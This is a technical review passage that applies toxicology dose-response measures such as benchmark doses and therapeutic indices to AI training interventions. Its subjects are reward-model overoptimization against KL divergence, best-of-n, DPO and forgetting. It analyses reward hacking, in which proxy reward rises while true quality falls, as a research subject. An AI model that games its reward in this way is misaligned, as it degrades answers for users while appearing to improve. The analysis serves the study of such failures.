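Animal studies show the same thing on a large scale. More and colleagues report that the estimated effect at the NOAEL averages close to 10% for yes-or-no harms, and that an undetected effect there may be larger. They recommend using a benchmark dose instead, the dose at which the fitted curve reaches a harm level chosen in advance. The TD10 of 6.9 in the invented sweep is a benchmark dose. For safety decisions, assessors normally use the lower end of its uncertainty interval, so less data leads to a more cautious answer. In this example, the lower end would be just under 6 with 200 prompts per dose and roughly 4 with 20. Keeping the last training checkpoint at which a test finds no significant harm has the same problem as using the NOAEL, and developers who do this could use a benchmark dose instead.

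### Rare and severe harms

For harms such as helping someone make a poison, the TD50 is useless because no developer would accept a dose at which half of a model's answers were harmful. Even the TD1 is far too high. The relevant rates are so low that a sweep will probably record no events.

A clean record sets a limit on the rate, but a weak one. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no events in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

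$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 trials produce no harmful answers, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that gives a million answers a day would give 1,000 harmful ones. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a harmful answer, all at the same dose. A team that divides 3,000 trials evenly among six doses has 500 at each, so even with no harmful answers it can only rule out rates above about 0.6% at each dose.

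A low-dose estimate from a fitted curve can't replace those trials, because in the invented sweep the estimated dose for a 0.1% rate already varied more than twofold depending on which points were used. It seems better to leave severe harms out of the ratio and compute it for a common, milder harm. The team can then report separately how many trials it ran at the intended dose without a severe event, and what rate of severe events those trials rule out.

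### Effects that rise and then fall

The ratio requires each level of an effect to correspond to one dose. If an effect rises and later falls, most levels correspond to two. Benefit can do this, as when gold reward rises and then falls under harder optimization. Suppose benefit goes from 0 to 80% and back to 20%. It passes 50% on the way up, which gives the ED50, and again on the way down. The second crossing is best treated as an upper limit of the therapeutic window, because beyond it the intervention no longer helps enough cases, whether or not it also does harm.

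A fall in harm is more misleading. Suppose the invented team adds a dose of 32, most answers turn into nonsense, and factual errors drop from 45% to 10%. The TD10 then has two values, 6.9 and 32. More and colleagues describe the same pattern in rats given lasiocarpine, a plant toxin. The group on the highest dose had fewer tumors than the groups on lower doses, presumably because all its females had died by week 69. They allow assessors to leave out such a dose if they can justify it on biological grounds. For a language model, it makes sense to count nonsense as a harm endpoint with its own TD10. The team can then fit the curve for factual errors up to the dose at which the model stops writing meaningful answers.

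The standard curves of More and colleagues only rise or only fall, so fitting one to data that rise and then fall gives a poor estimate of both sides. When none of the curves fits well, More and colleagues suggest plotting the best-fitting one against the data.

### Harm that starts with the first increment

Some harms may have no threshold, so that even the smallest dose does a little harm. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, claims to have found this in groups of AI agents, each a copy of a language model playing a character. Ten agents held a conversation in which an authority figure put them under growing pressure to accept coercion. The dose was the share of agents given an extra instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect the vulnerable. In 1,174 simulations across 16 languages, an index that Fukui calls dissociation rose with the dose in 15 of the languages. A line that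 bent at a dose of 50% fitted the data no better than a straight one, and Fukui concludes that "there is no safe dose".

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. Its doses were 0, 30, 50, 70 and 100%, so it could not have detected a safe region below 30%. Fukui tested for a bend only at 50%, and failing to find one there doesn't show that the line is straight everywhere else.

A deeper problem is that Fukui's harm endpoint can count the intervention's success as harm. The endpoint, a dissociation index, adds the share of remarks with private thoughts to the share with protective language and subtracts the share with sexual content, after putting all three on a common scale. The instruction was meant to produce protective language, so if it works perfectly and the agents' private thoughts don't change, the index rises. A second index, for "collective pathology", reverses the signs of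 the protective and sexual terms. The two indices always add up to twice the private-thoughts score, so when that score is constant, any fall in one forces an equal rise in the other. The formulas alone could therefore produce an apparent trade-off between visible safety and hidden damage.

Other results in the paper cast doubt on the general claim. In an earlier English experiment, giving the instruction to two of the ten agents cut the pathology index from 1.27 to 0.32, so the first increment was very beneficial by that measure. Fukui found the dissociation index invalid for comparing models because GPT-4o-mini expressed almost no private thoughts. The instruction was in English even when the agents spoke another language, and Fukui acknowledges that this mismatch might explain a reversal in Japanese, where the pathology index rose with the dose.

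If a real harm had no threshold, the team could still compute a ratio. Toxicologists conventionally consider it inappropriate to name a no-effect level for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA. According to More and colleagues, they can instead divide the lower limit of the benchmark dose by the dose people actually receive, and call the result the margin of exposure. In the invented sweep the lower limit is just under 6, so a model that the team deploys at dose 2 has a margin of almost 3. But no dose would be free of harm, so someone would have to decide how much harm to accept for the benefit.

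### Alternatives to the ratio

If someone has to decide that anyway, it may be simpler to set a cap on harm and use the dose that gives the most benefit under it. Steering researchers have done this with a cap on lost capability. In the invented sweep, a cap of 5% allows a dose of about 4.7, which corrects 74% of the mistakes. This method gives both a dose and its benefit, whereas the ratio ignores efficacy. Two interventions can both have a ratio of 2.5 even if one helps at most 60% of cases and the other 95%.

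Uncertainty matters as much for a cap on harm as it does for the ratio. At dose 4 the team saw harm in 6 of 200 prompts (3%), which is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. If the team wants 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 5%, the highest tested dose that qualifies is 2, which helps in only 35% of cases.

Another alternative is the share of cases with benefit and no harm. To compute it, the team must know whether the same answers that corrected the user also contained new errors. The separate benefit and harm percentages give only a range:

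| Dose | Benefit and no harm, lowest possible | Benefit and no harm, highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 35% |
| 4 | 67% | 70% |
| 8 | 78% | 88% |
| 16 | 48% | 55% |

Under this measure, a new error counts as no worse than a missed correction, so dose 8 ranks first regardless of the overlap, even though it harms 12% of cases and would fail a 5% cap. If the team thinks one new error is as bad as ten missed corrections, it can subtract ten times the harm rate from the benefit rate. Dose 4 then scores 40 points, dose 2 scores 25, and dose 8 scores −30.

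The cap is probably the best of these measures for choosing a dose of one intervention on one model, because the team has to state how much harm it will tolerate and can still see the benefit. The ratio is more useful when the team can't control the dose precisely. In the invented sweep, a developer who aims for the ED50 can overshoot by a factor of about 2.5 before harm reaches 10%.

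## Optimization pressure measured by KL divergence

Optimization against a reward model has produced some of the cleanest dose-response curves for any AI intervention. Researchers usually plot these curves against KL divergence, and simple formulas fit them well. The formulas also give a ratio between the dose with the greatest benefit and the dose at which the benefit is gone. For a given optimization method, this ratio is the same for every reward model, good or bad, so it can't measure how safe any of them is.

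### Gold reward as a function of dose

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgments of answer quality than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, the "gold" model, instead. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They kept 10% of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

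With $d$ for the square root of KL divergence, two formulas fit the results. For best-of-n,

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the average gold reward minus the reference model's average. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between reward models and between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the curve bends back down.

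Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

Gao and colleagues warn that their formula for reinforcement learning probably doesn't hold at very low doses. Its slope is infinite at zero, which would mean that the benefit per unit of dose grows without limit as the dose approaches zero. They tried formulas with a finite slope, but one extrapolated much worse and another needed an extra constant. An effective dose defined by a small benefit would lie in this doubtful range.

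Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of gold reward on average, so average gold reward keeps rising however hard the selection. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

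The safe dose seems to depend mostly on the reward model. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so gold reward peaked at a higher KL divergence. The size of the language model mattered much less. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 6 billion weights as with 1.2 billion. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold reward at any given dose. It had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

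### The KL divergence of best-of-n

The formula that gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from n has a short derivation. Rank all the answers the reference model might give by their proxy score, and let $u$ be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single random answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of n answers falls below $u$ only if all n of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so its probability density at $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

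$$KL = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of n answers.

The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes the formula as an upper bound that is exact only under some assumptions. The formula can be far above the true KL divergence when few answers are possible. If a model answers "yes" half the time and the proxy scores "yes" higher, the best of 1,000 answers is practically always "yes". The true KL divergence is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the formula is probably close for them, but it could greatly overstate the dose for multiple-choice questions.

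KL divergence also sets a minimum effective dose. If the true reward runs from 0 to some maximum, Aminian and colleagues show that the average gain can't exceed that maximum times $\sqrt{KL/2}$. A gain of half the maximum therefore requires at least 0.5 nats, even with a perfect reward model. From 2 nats upward, the limit is uninformative because it allows a gain equal to the maximum.

### The peak and the return to zero

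For best-of-n, the peak is where the slope of the curve is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

The gold reward there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but by the formula that is the dose at which the maximum occurs.) Gold reward returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the optimized model is no better on average than the reference model.

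For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta$, which is zero when $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Gold reward returns to zero when $\ln d = \alpha/\beta$.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, in $d$ | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Return to zero, in $d$ | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |
| Ratio in $d$ | 2 | $e$, about 2.7 |
| Ratio in KL divergence | 4 | $e^2$, about 7.4 |

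Gao and colleagues don't report these ratios, which follow from their formulas by simple algebra. Both constants cancel, so a poor reward model whose gold reward peaks at 0.1 nats and a good one whose gold reward peaks at 2 nats have the same best-of-n ratio of 4, although the good one can take 20 times the dose before its gold reward starts to fall.

The ratio is constant only because of the formula. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues also tried $d(\alpha - \beta d^\gamma)$, for which the ratio in $d$ is $(1+\gamma)^{1/\gamma}$. This is 2 when $\gamma$ is 1 and approaches $e$ as $\gamma$ shrinks toward 0. Another alternative replaced $\ln d$ with $\ln(1+d)$, which makes the ratio vary between 2 and $e$ depending on $\alpha/\beta$. A difference in the ratio that comes only from the choice of formula is not evidence that one training run was safer than another.

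The ratio also misses real improvements. Developers can collect new human judgments during training and build a fresh reward model for each of k rounds. Gao and colleagues estimate the effect by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Under this formula, the peak and the return to zero both move to k times their old distance, so the ratio between the two distances is still $e$. The maximum gold reward also grows k-fold. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short.

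The harmful dose in the ratio may also lie outside the data. For best-of-n, the return to zero comes at four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak is above 2.5 nats, the return to zero is above 10 nats, the most that Gao and colleagues tested. Choosing the best of 32 answers gives a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats, so if a reward model can usefully choose among more than 32 answers, its return to zero is an extrapolation.

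### The same ratio in samples

If the dose is the number of samples, the ratio for best-of-n isn't even constant. Converting the peak and the return to zero with the best-of-n KL formula gives:

| Peak | Samples at the peak | Return to zero | Samples at the return to zero | Ratio in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 6.3 | 4 nats | 147 | 23 |
| 2 nats | 19 | 8 nats | 8,100 | 425 |
| 3 nats | 54 | 12 nats | 442,000 | 8,300 |

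These figures are calculated from the two formulas, not measured, and the last row extrapolates the curve well beyond the tested range. They show that a ratio of 4 in nats can correspond to a ratio of 23, or of more than 400, in the quantity that developers set.

The gold reward lost by overshooting the peak is a more useful measure for a developer. Suppose gold reward peaks at 2 nats, or 19 samples. Under the formula, taking 38 samples instead loses about 2% of the maximum gain, and taking 190 loses about 21%. Both losses depend on where the peak is, so unlike the ratio, they differ between reward models.

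### One net curve instead of two

Gold reward is a single curve in which benefits and harms offset each other, so it doesn't provide the separate benefit and harm curves that a therapeutic index needs. When gold reward returns to zero, every answer might be as good as before optimization, or half might be much better and half much worse.

The two terms in the best-of-n formula, $\alpha d - \beta d^2$, are parts of one fitted curve, and nobody has observed either term separately. A different formula with an equally good fit would divide the same data differently, so the fit doesn't establish that the first term is benefit and the second is harm.

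Choosing other points on the curve doesn't help. A team could divide the dose at which gold reward falls back to half its maximum by the dose at which it first reaches that level. For best-of-n, this ratio is 5.8 in $d$ and 34 in KL divergence. The ratio is still the same for every reward model, and at the "harmful" dose the optimized model is better than the reference model.

Averages also hide what happens on individual prompts. On one prompt that Gao and colleagues used, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold score rose, fell and rose again as the best answer was picked from a larger set. The first answer was a confused passage about mussels, with a gold score of −0.52. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, although its proxy score was much higher than the sponge's. The best of 30,000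 was about potholes and scored 0.55.

The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, though few people would prefer it. Gold reward in this experiment is the score from a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup doesn't capture the further mismatch between labels and what people actually want. A curve based on human judgments might peak earlier.

A real index would need at least two measurements at each n. One could be the share of prompts on which the answer improves by some fixed amount, and the other could be the share on which it contains a new false statement or a page of padding. For best-of-n, this would take little extra sampling, since a team can reuse the answers it samples for the largest n at every smaller n.

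### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods skip the reward model and train the language model itself on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a penalty that limits how far the model moves from the reference model. These methods have no proxy score to exploit, so one might expect the curve to keep rising.

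In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged how often a model's summary beat the human-written one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, it often peaked after the model had seen only a quarter of the training data.

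The cause seems to be that the data leave too much undetermined. Suppose the possible answers are A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons, one in which A is preferred to B and one in which B is preferred to A. A model that gives A and B half the time each has the lowest possible DPO loss, but so does a model that always gives C, which nobody judged. Real datasets also cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift probability onto answers for which there is no evidence.

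These results raise further doubts about the constant ratio. Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data aren't enough to determine whether the ratio in KL divergence is 7.4 or 4. With 256 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell such similar curves apart.

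Model size mattered more here than it did for Gao and colleagues. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the three methods. This is probably because the language model also serves as the reward model in direct alignment, so a larger model improves both. Gao and colleagues kept the same reward model when they changed the size of the language model.

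Developers can't find the peak from the usual training statistics. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the win rate and how often the model ranked preferred answers above rejected ones. To find the peak, someone has to judge the outputs at several doses, as in a drug trial.

### Preference data and the KL budget

If errors in the reward model limit the dose, a reward model trained on more human comparisons should allow a higher dose. Gao and colleagues found that more data generally gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, though proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. They didn't find as clean a law for the amount of data as for the size of the reward model.

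Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the most nats that the optimized model may move, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

The argument models optimization as choosing among answers whose gold rewards are drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of N draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ when N is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the data can't support a better choice than the best of 2M, which limits the gain to roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$. Separately, a model whose KL divergence from its starting point is K nats can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so the gain is capped by the smaller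 of the two limits.

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, while a larger one risks overoptimization with no added benefit. If the budget grows as ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, ten times as many comparisons justify 2.3 more nats.

The theory doesn't fix the budget very precisely. Aouad and colleagues prove an upper limit based on 2M answers, but the procedure they construct to approach it compares every pair among only $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. The budgets are the logarithms of these two numbers, which for 300,000 comparisons are 13.3 and 6.7 nats. The budgets differ by a factor of 2, although the resulting gains differ by a factor of only about 1.4. Both figures assume that every answer in the data is relevant to every prompt. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant, the upper limit drops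 from 13.3 to 6.4 nats, and the proof that a procedure can get close to it no longer applies. Nobody has measured that fraction for a real dataset, and Aouad and colleagues treat it as a stylized quantity.

Aouad and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. A gold model with 70 billion weights labeled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of them. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also tried reweighting the answers by their proxy scores. In some runs, they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

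The square root of ln M fit the peak rewards closely. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation that a curve explains, ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across ten settings. In the setting with the best fit, M itself reached only 0.571 and its square root 0.803, which rules out anything like steady growth with more data. The evidence against plain ln M is much weaker. Plain ln M reached 0.990 in the same setting and fit slightly better than its square root for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. As M grows from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ln M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6. Over that range, the square root of ln M is nearly a linear function of ln M, so the two are hard to distinguish.

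The more important gap for a dose limit is that the fits relate M to the height of the peak, not to its location. The law could describe the height correctly even if the best KL divergence didn't grow with ln M. The experiment also stopped at 8 nats, well below the 13.3 nats that the theory allows for the largest dataset. Aouad and colleagues leave tests that use human preferences or involve actually training the language model to future work.

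Even if the law holds, it gives only half of an index, because it can suggest where more optimization stops helping but not where it starts to do harm. The formula levels off when K passes ln M and never falls, since it describes the best possible result within a budget, and a developer can always leave part of the budget unused.

### The hacking threshold

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) defines a limit that doesn't depend on a fitted formula. This hacking threshold is the value of a setting, such as the n in best-of-n, beyond which true reward falls even though proxy reward and KL divergence continue to rise. Because true reward is highest at the threshold, the threshold is a cautious upper limit for a therapeutic window, but using it as the harmful dose in an index would be misleading.

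Not every curve has such a threshold. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes, according to whether a higher proxy score goes with a better or a worse answer at the two ends of the proxy's range:

| Shape | Among the lowest-scoring answers, a higher score means | Among the highest-scoring answers, a higher score means | Effect of a higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Better | Better | Always helps, so there is no harmful dose |
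| Reward hacking | Better | Worse | Helps, then hurts |
| Reward grokking | Worse | Better | Hurts, then helps |
| Immediate decline | Worse | Worse | Always hurts, so there is no effective dose |

The top of the range matters so much because best-of-n picks the answer with the highest proxy score. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. A single random answer is rarely in that group, but the best of 14 is about half the time, and the best of 50 is more than 90% of the time. With about 50 or more samples, a method that relied less on the proxy achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

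Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that these four shapes are the only ones, because the curve can turn at most once. The theorem is supposed to cover any bounded true reward, and that is too broad. Suppose an answer at percentile $u$ of the proxy score has a true reward of $u - u^{10} + u^{100}$, which is never negative and never above 1. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+10} + \frac{n}{n+100}$$

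This rises to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 around n = 26, and then climbs toward 1. It would count as monotonic improvement in the table, since a higher score means a better answer at both ends. The claim does hold for best-of-n if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That condition may be common, but a team that stops its sweep at the first peak is assuming that it holds.

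A bounded true reward is also a reason to doubt that gold reward returns to zero. As n grows, best-of-n converges on the answers with the highest proxy score, and the curve levels off at their true reward. If those answers are mediocre but still better than the reference model's average, gold reward never returns to zero and the ratio of 4 doesn't exist. Gao and colleagues' formula decreases without limit, so it must be wrong at high enough doses if the true reward has a minimum.

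To find the threshold, Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, an algorithm that needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It looks for the n at which a further increase would leave the average true reward unchanged. They tested it on a language model with 1.4 billion weights and proxies with 44 million weights. The proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. HedgeTune found the peak when gold reward rose and then fell. In cases where the proxy conflicted with the gold model throughout, the best choice was no optimization. The need for true scores is a drawback, but a team that wants an index has to collect them anyway.

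### Best-of-n without the decline

Soft best-of-n is a variant of best-of-n that picks one of the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely, instead of always taking the top one. A second setting, besides n, controls how strongly it favors high scores. Aminian and colleagues found that this variant reduced overoptimization, especially with poor proxies. If the second setting stays fixed and the scores are bounded, the KL divergence approaches a limit as n grows, so taking more samples eventually adds almost nothing to the dose.

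Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that the performance of their variant of best-of-n doesn't decay no matter how many answers it samples. Ordinary best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it was under the reference model, so rare answers with inflated scores gain influence as n grows. Their variant penalizes selection that makes answers more likely by more than a chosen factor. An earlier variant used a different penalty for the same purpose, but Sriraman and Block note that ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly outperformed it in practice.

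When n is the dose axis, the proof shows that the window has no upper edge, so a therapeutic index in n has no harmful dose for its numerator. But the guarantee holds only if the penalty is set appropriately, and a developer can still get that wrong. If the penalty is too weak, the method behaves like ordinary best-of-n. The dose axis that has a window is probably now the strength of the penalty, and nobody seems to have plotted benefit and harm against that.

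The guarantee also covers only the win rate, how often the chosen answer beats one from the reference model. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward usually agree about which of two typical answers is better. Sriraman and Block show that this agreement doesn't guarantee a good average true reward, because comparisons record only which answer won, not by how much. A model that gives slightly better answers 99% of the time and a disastrous one 1% of the time would have an excellent win rate. A win-rate curve that never turns down is therefore little help in finding the safe dose when harms are rare and severe.

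## Does the same KL divergence mean the same dose?

Gao and colleagues fitted separate curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning because a nat of KL divergence has different effects in the two methods. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence to reach the same gain in gold reward, and far more before gold reward began to fall. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the reference model already gives, so it stays close to that model. Reinforcement learning builds each update on the one before, so the changes accumulate.

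A constant difference in potency between the two methods wouldn't affect the therapeutic index. But their fitted curves have different shapes, so there is probably no fixed conversion factor between them.

### Why nats are not interchangeable

Gao and colleagues give two reasons for not using KL divergence to compare methods. One is that some changes increase KL divergence without affecting the reward. Suppose a reference model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training makes it always open with "Sure". The KL divergence is 0.69 nats, but the change makes nobody better or worse off.

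A small, targeted change can also alter behavior a great deal. Suppose the reference model gives lethal medical advice in one answer out of a million, and the changed model gives it in one out of a thousand. The KL divergence is only 0.006 nats, less than a hundredth of that from the new greeting.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but its gold reward then peaked higher. Both methods directly push up proxy reward, so it makes sense that it tracks the amount of optimization better. But it is still an awkward dose axis because its scale is specific to one reward model.

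### One curve for forgetting

The best evidence that KL divergence can measure dose across training methods concerns a different harm, catastrophic forgetting. A model fine-tuned on a new task often gets worse at older ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on answers from an outside source with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own correct answers.

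"RL's Razor" trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, chemistry questions or using software tools, and tested them on six general benchmarks. It also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether the model could still open and close drawers. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the old abilities than supervised fine-tuning did.

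Shenfeld and colleagues then plotted forgetting against KL divergence, measured on prompts from the new task. For the language models, a single quadratic curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. They attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

The fit was much tighter in a toy experiment with a small image classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained the classifier to label pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. A digit label counted as correct if it was odd or even to match the digit shown, so a picture of a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained the classifier further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at labeling clothing.

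Many ways of labeling the digits are 100% accurate, but they lie at different distances from the starting model. If that model divides its guesses equally among the five even labels, a model that always answers 0 is 1.61 nats away, one that answers 0 or 4 with equal probability is 0.92 nats away, and one that keeps the original split is 0 nats away. Across about 500 runs and checkpoints for each training method, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change explained at most 58%, and measures of activation change at most 55%.

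The toy experiment also came close to a controlled trial of the dose. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which accurate labels would move the classifier least, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that how far training moves the model matters more than the training method, at least in a small classifier. They acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities, and that nobody knows whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

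### The benefit curve differs

The shared curve describes only the harm, which is forgetting. On the chemistry questions, reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy as supervised fine-tuning with a much smaller KL divergence. At the same dose, the two methods therefore caused similar forgetting but different amounts of learning.

A short proof by Shenfeld and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose a model gives a correct answer with probability $p$. The smallest change that makes it always correct is to drop the wrong answers and keep the right ones in their old proportions. The KL divergence of that change is

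$$KL = -\ln p$$

A model that starts right a quarter of the time must therefore move at least 1.39 nats. Under idealized conditions that real neural networks don't strictly satisfy, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends up at this minimum. Supervised fine-tuning can end up much farther from the starting model, depending on whose answers it copies.

A therapeutic index in nats could still be useful here. Suppose, using invented numbers, that forgetting becomes unacceptable at 3 nats with either method, and that reinforcement learning teaches the task at 1.5 nats while supervised fine-tuning takes 2.5. The indices would be 2 and 1.2, and comparing them would be fair because both methods have the same harm curve. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on a reward model share neither a benefit curve nor a harm curve, so comparing their indices would be much less informative.

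### A weaker link in other experiments

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the link between forgetting and KL divergence was weaker. They trained two small language models on each of three tasks: following instructions, answering general knowledge questions, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For each task they used reinforcement learning and two supervised methods, one that trained the model on a larger model's answers and one that trained it on its own correct answers. Across the 18 results, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so KL divergence explained only 27% of the variation in forgetting.

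Their results for the smaller Llama model show part of the reason:

| New task | Training method | KL divergence | Accuracy lost on other tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Supervised, own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| General knowledge | Supervised, larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| General knowledge | Reinforcement learning | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Countdown | Supervised, own answers | 796.7 | 25.3 |
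| Countdown | Supervised, larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Countdown | Reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |

A KL divergence of 39 on general knowledge accompanied a large loss, while a divergence of 71 on Countdown accompanied no loss. The scale of the measure seems to differ between tasks. When we use the published figures to calculate the correlation separately for each task, it rises to 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two.

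These higher figures mostly reflect the gap between reinforcement learning, which was low on both measures, and the other methods. Between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL divergence caused more forgetting in only two of the six comparisons. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL divergence from just 100 examples, so noise may account for some of the reversals.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a more direct exception. They used the same language model as Shenfeld and colleagues and questions from the same science collection. Their reinforcement learning model forgot less than their supervised one despite a larger KL divergence from the starting model. This isn't a clean replication, because they began reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so one model was trained once and the other twice.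 They also measured KL divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one.

Penalizing KL divergence doesn't reliably prevent forgetting either. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) taught four models new facts from news-style and biomedical documents. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty damaged instruction following, math and coding about as much as fine-tuning without one.

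The choice of prompts may explain some of these failures. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a penalty on new-task prompts protects old tasks only if old-task and new-task prompts are similar enough. In principle, a model could behave exactly as before on every new-task prompt and completely differently on all others, and its dose measured on the new-task prompts would be zero.

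A theorem in *TMS* (2026) uses KL divergence on the old prompts to limit how much an average score can change. For scores between 0 and 1, the limit is the average of $\sqrt{2\,KL}$ over the prompts, and the inequality behind the theorem supports a limit half as large. At 0.02 nats on every prompt, the smaller limit means accuracy can't fall by more than 10 percentage points. But a model can move a long way from the reference model without getting any worse, which is one possible explanation for the result of Rojas Nunez and colleagues.

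The relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues found on new-task prompts has no such guarantee. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) nevertheless assumes it, though only for models that do equally well on the new task. That restriction seems sensible given how much the benefit curves differ.

### High proxy reward at a tiny dose

Even with one method and one set of prompts, KL divergence may not limit how far a model exploits its reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

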